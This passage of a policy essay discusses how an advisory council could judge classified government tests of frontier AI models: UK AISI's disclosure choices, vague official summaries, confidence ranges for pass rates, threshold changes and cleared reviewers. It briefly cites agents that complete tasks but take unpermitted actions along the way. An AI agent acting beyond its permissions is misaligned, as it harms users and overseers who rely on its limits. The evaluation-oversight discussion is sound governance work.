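UK AISI has varied in how much it publishes. In May 2024 it released results for five models under colour names such as "Red" and "Purple". It reported that several models had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, but did not say which companies had made them. In November 2024, UK AISI and the American institute that later became CAISI published joint results for a named model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. UK AISI also wrote a dozen or more reports on OpenAI's biological safeguards, but the public has seen only OpenAI's general account of them.

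These choices mostly depend on how dangerous each fact is, since a score helps an attacker far less than a working method does. Using colour names instead of real ones is a reasonable compromise when a company would otherwise refuse to take part. An advisory council could use such results to judge how fast AI abilities are growing, but it could not tell a particular company to fix its model.

UK AISI still chooses which results to publish, so readers cannot rule out selective reporting. It could address this by publishing an annual count of models tested, results published and results withheld, with a reason for each group. British readers can already compare some government results with developers' claims. The November 2024 report shows that the American centre could once publish similar results.

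### Advice from summaries alone

If the President's Council receives only short summaries, they may contain little, as a real example shows. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House as saying that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography, which protects things such as bank transfers and private messages, "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

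The government's carefully worded sentence would be true even if the discoveries threatened everyone in two years, or one important system now. A council that endorsed it as "AI is no threat to encryption" would be claiming more than the government did. The council should ask which systems the discoveries affect, what period "immediate" covers and who made the assessment. It can publish these questions even if the answers have to stay classified.

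A council can also do useful work without seeing any results. It can judge whether the tests, as officials describe them, cover the risks in its remit. It would notice that the framework leaves out open models and does not clearly define "state of the art". It can compare summaries from different agencies and ask about contradictions. It can also give conditional advice, such as one set of precautions for a model above the threshold and another for a model below it. Officials who know the result can then apply the right advice without revealing the result to the council.

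Conditional advice of this kind is probably the best use of uncleared experts, because it draws on their knowledge without asking them to vouch for anything. But the council cannot tell from a summary whether a model is safe. It should also be wary of reports that give only the outcome of a task. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave AP the example of an agent that may book a flight correctly but make a huge mistake along the way, which only someone who looks at every step can see. A summary should therefore give both the number of tasks a model solved and the number of runs in which it did something it had no permission to do.

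### Small additions that would make a difference

Suppose an agency tests a model on a set of classified hacking tasks. The threshold is a success rate of 30%, the model solves 20% of the tasks, and the agency tells the council that the model is "below the threshold". How much the council can rely on that statement depends on the number of tasks.

| Tasks | Solved | 95% range for the true success rate | Is the model below 30%? |
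|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 8% to 42% | Cannot tell |
| 60 | 12 | 12% to 32% | Probably, but the test is too small to be sure |
| 200 | 40 | 15% to 26% | Yes, for tasks of this kind |

The range allows for luck in which tasks the testers chose. It assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the attacks that matter and that the testers drew out the model's best performance. The council cannot check either assumption from the numbers, but it needs only one more fact, the number of tasks, to tell a strong result from a nearly worthless one. If the agency withheld some results, the council can also work out the best and worst cases, as it could for the invented hacking report.

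If the agency objects that the score and the threshold are both classified, it can still disclose how they compare, with a sentence such as "The entire 95% range is below the threshold." This reveals neither number, but the agency could not truthfully write it in this example if it had tested only 20 or 60 tasks. As with a subgroup's findings, the agency should agree on the permitted answers in advance and always give one of them.

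The council should also ask when the agency set the threshold and whether anyone changed it afterwards. Because the agency both sets and applies the threshold, it could move it after seeing an inconvenient score. The dates would reveal this and are rarely sensitive. It would also help the council to know how close the model came to the threshold, in broad bands such as "far below", "near" and "above". A council that sees three successive models go from "far below" to "near" can warn the government to prepare, but it would have no reason to do so if all three were reported only as "below".

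Only someone with access to the restricted material can tell whether the tasks resemble serious attacks, whether the testers gave up too early, or whether the summary leaves out the worst result. Two or three cleared members would be enough to check this if they could read the full report, question the testers and choose some transcripts at random to read.

If the council has too few suitable members, it could borrow readers from the federally funded research centres, nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint some of these centres as outside assessors of the tests. They already have secure buildings and experienced staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Using them would add time to a review that lasts at most 30 days. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, also funds several of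 the centres, so they would be less independent of the agency whose tests they were judging than of the companies. The council should therefore choose the readers itself and include at least one who does not work for a centre with a Pentagon contract.

These requests are modest because the numbers fit on one page and a few cleared readers could finish in the time it takes to arrange a full council meeting. If the agencies won't disclose even the number of tasks, the council can still give its conditional advice, but it should state in the opening paragraph that it has not assessed how dangerous any model is.
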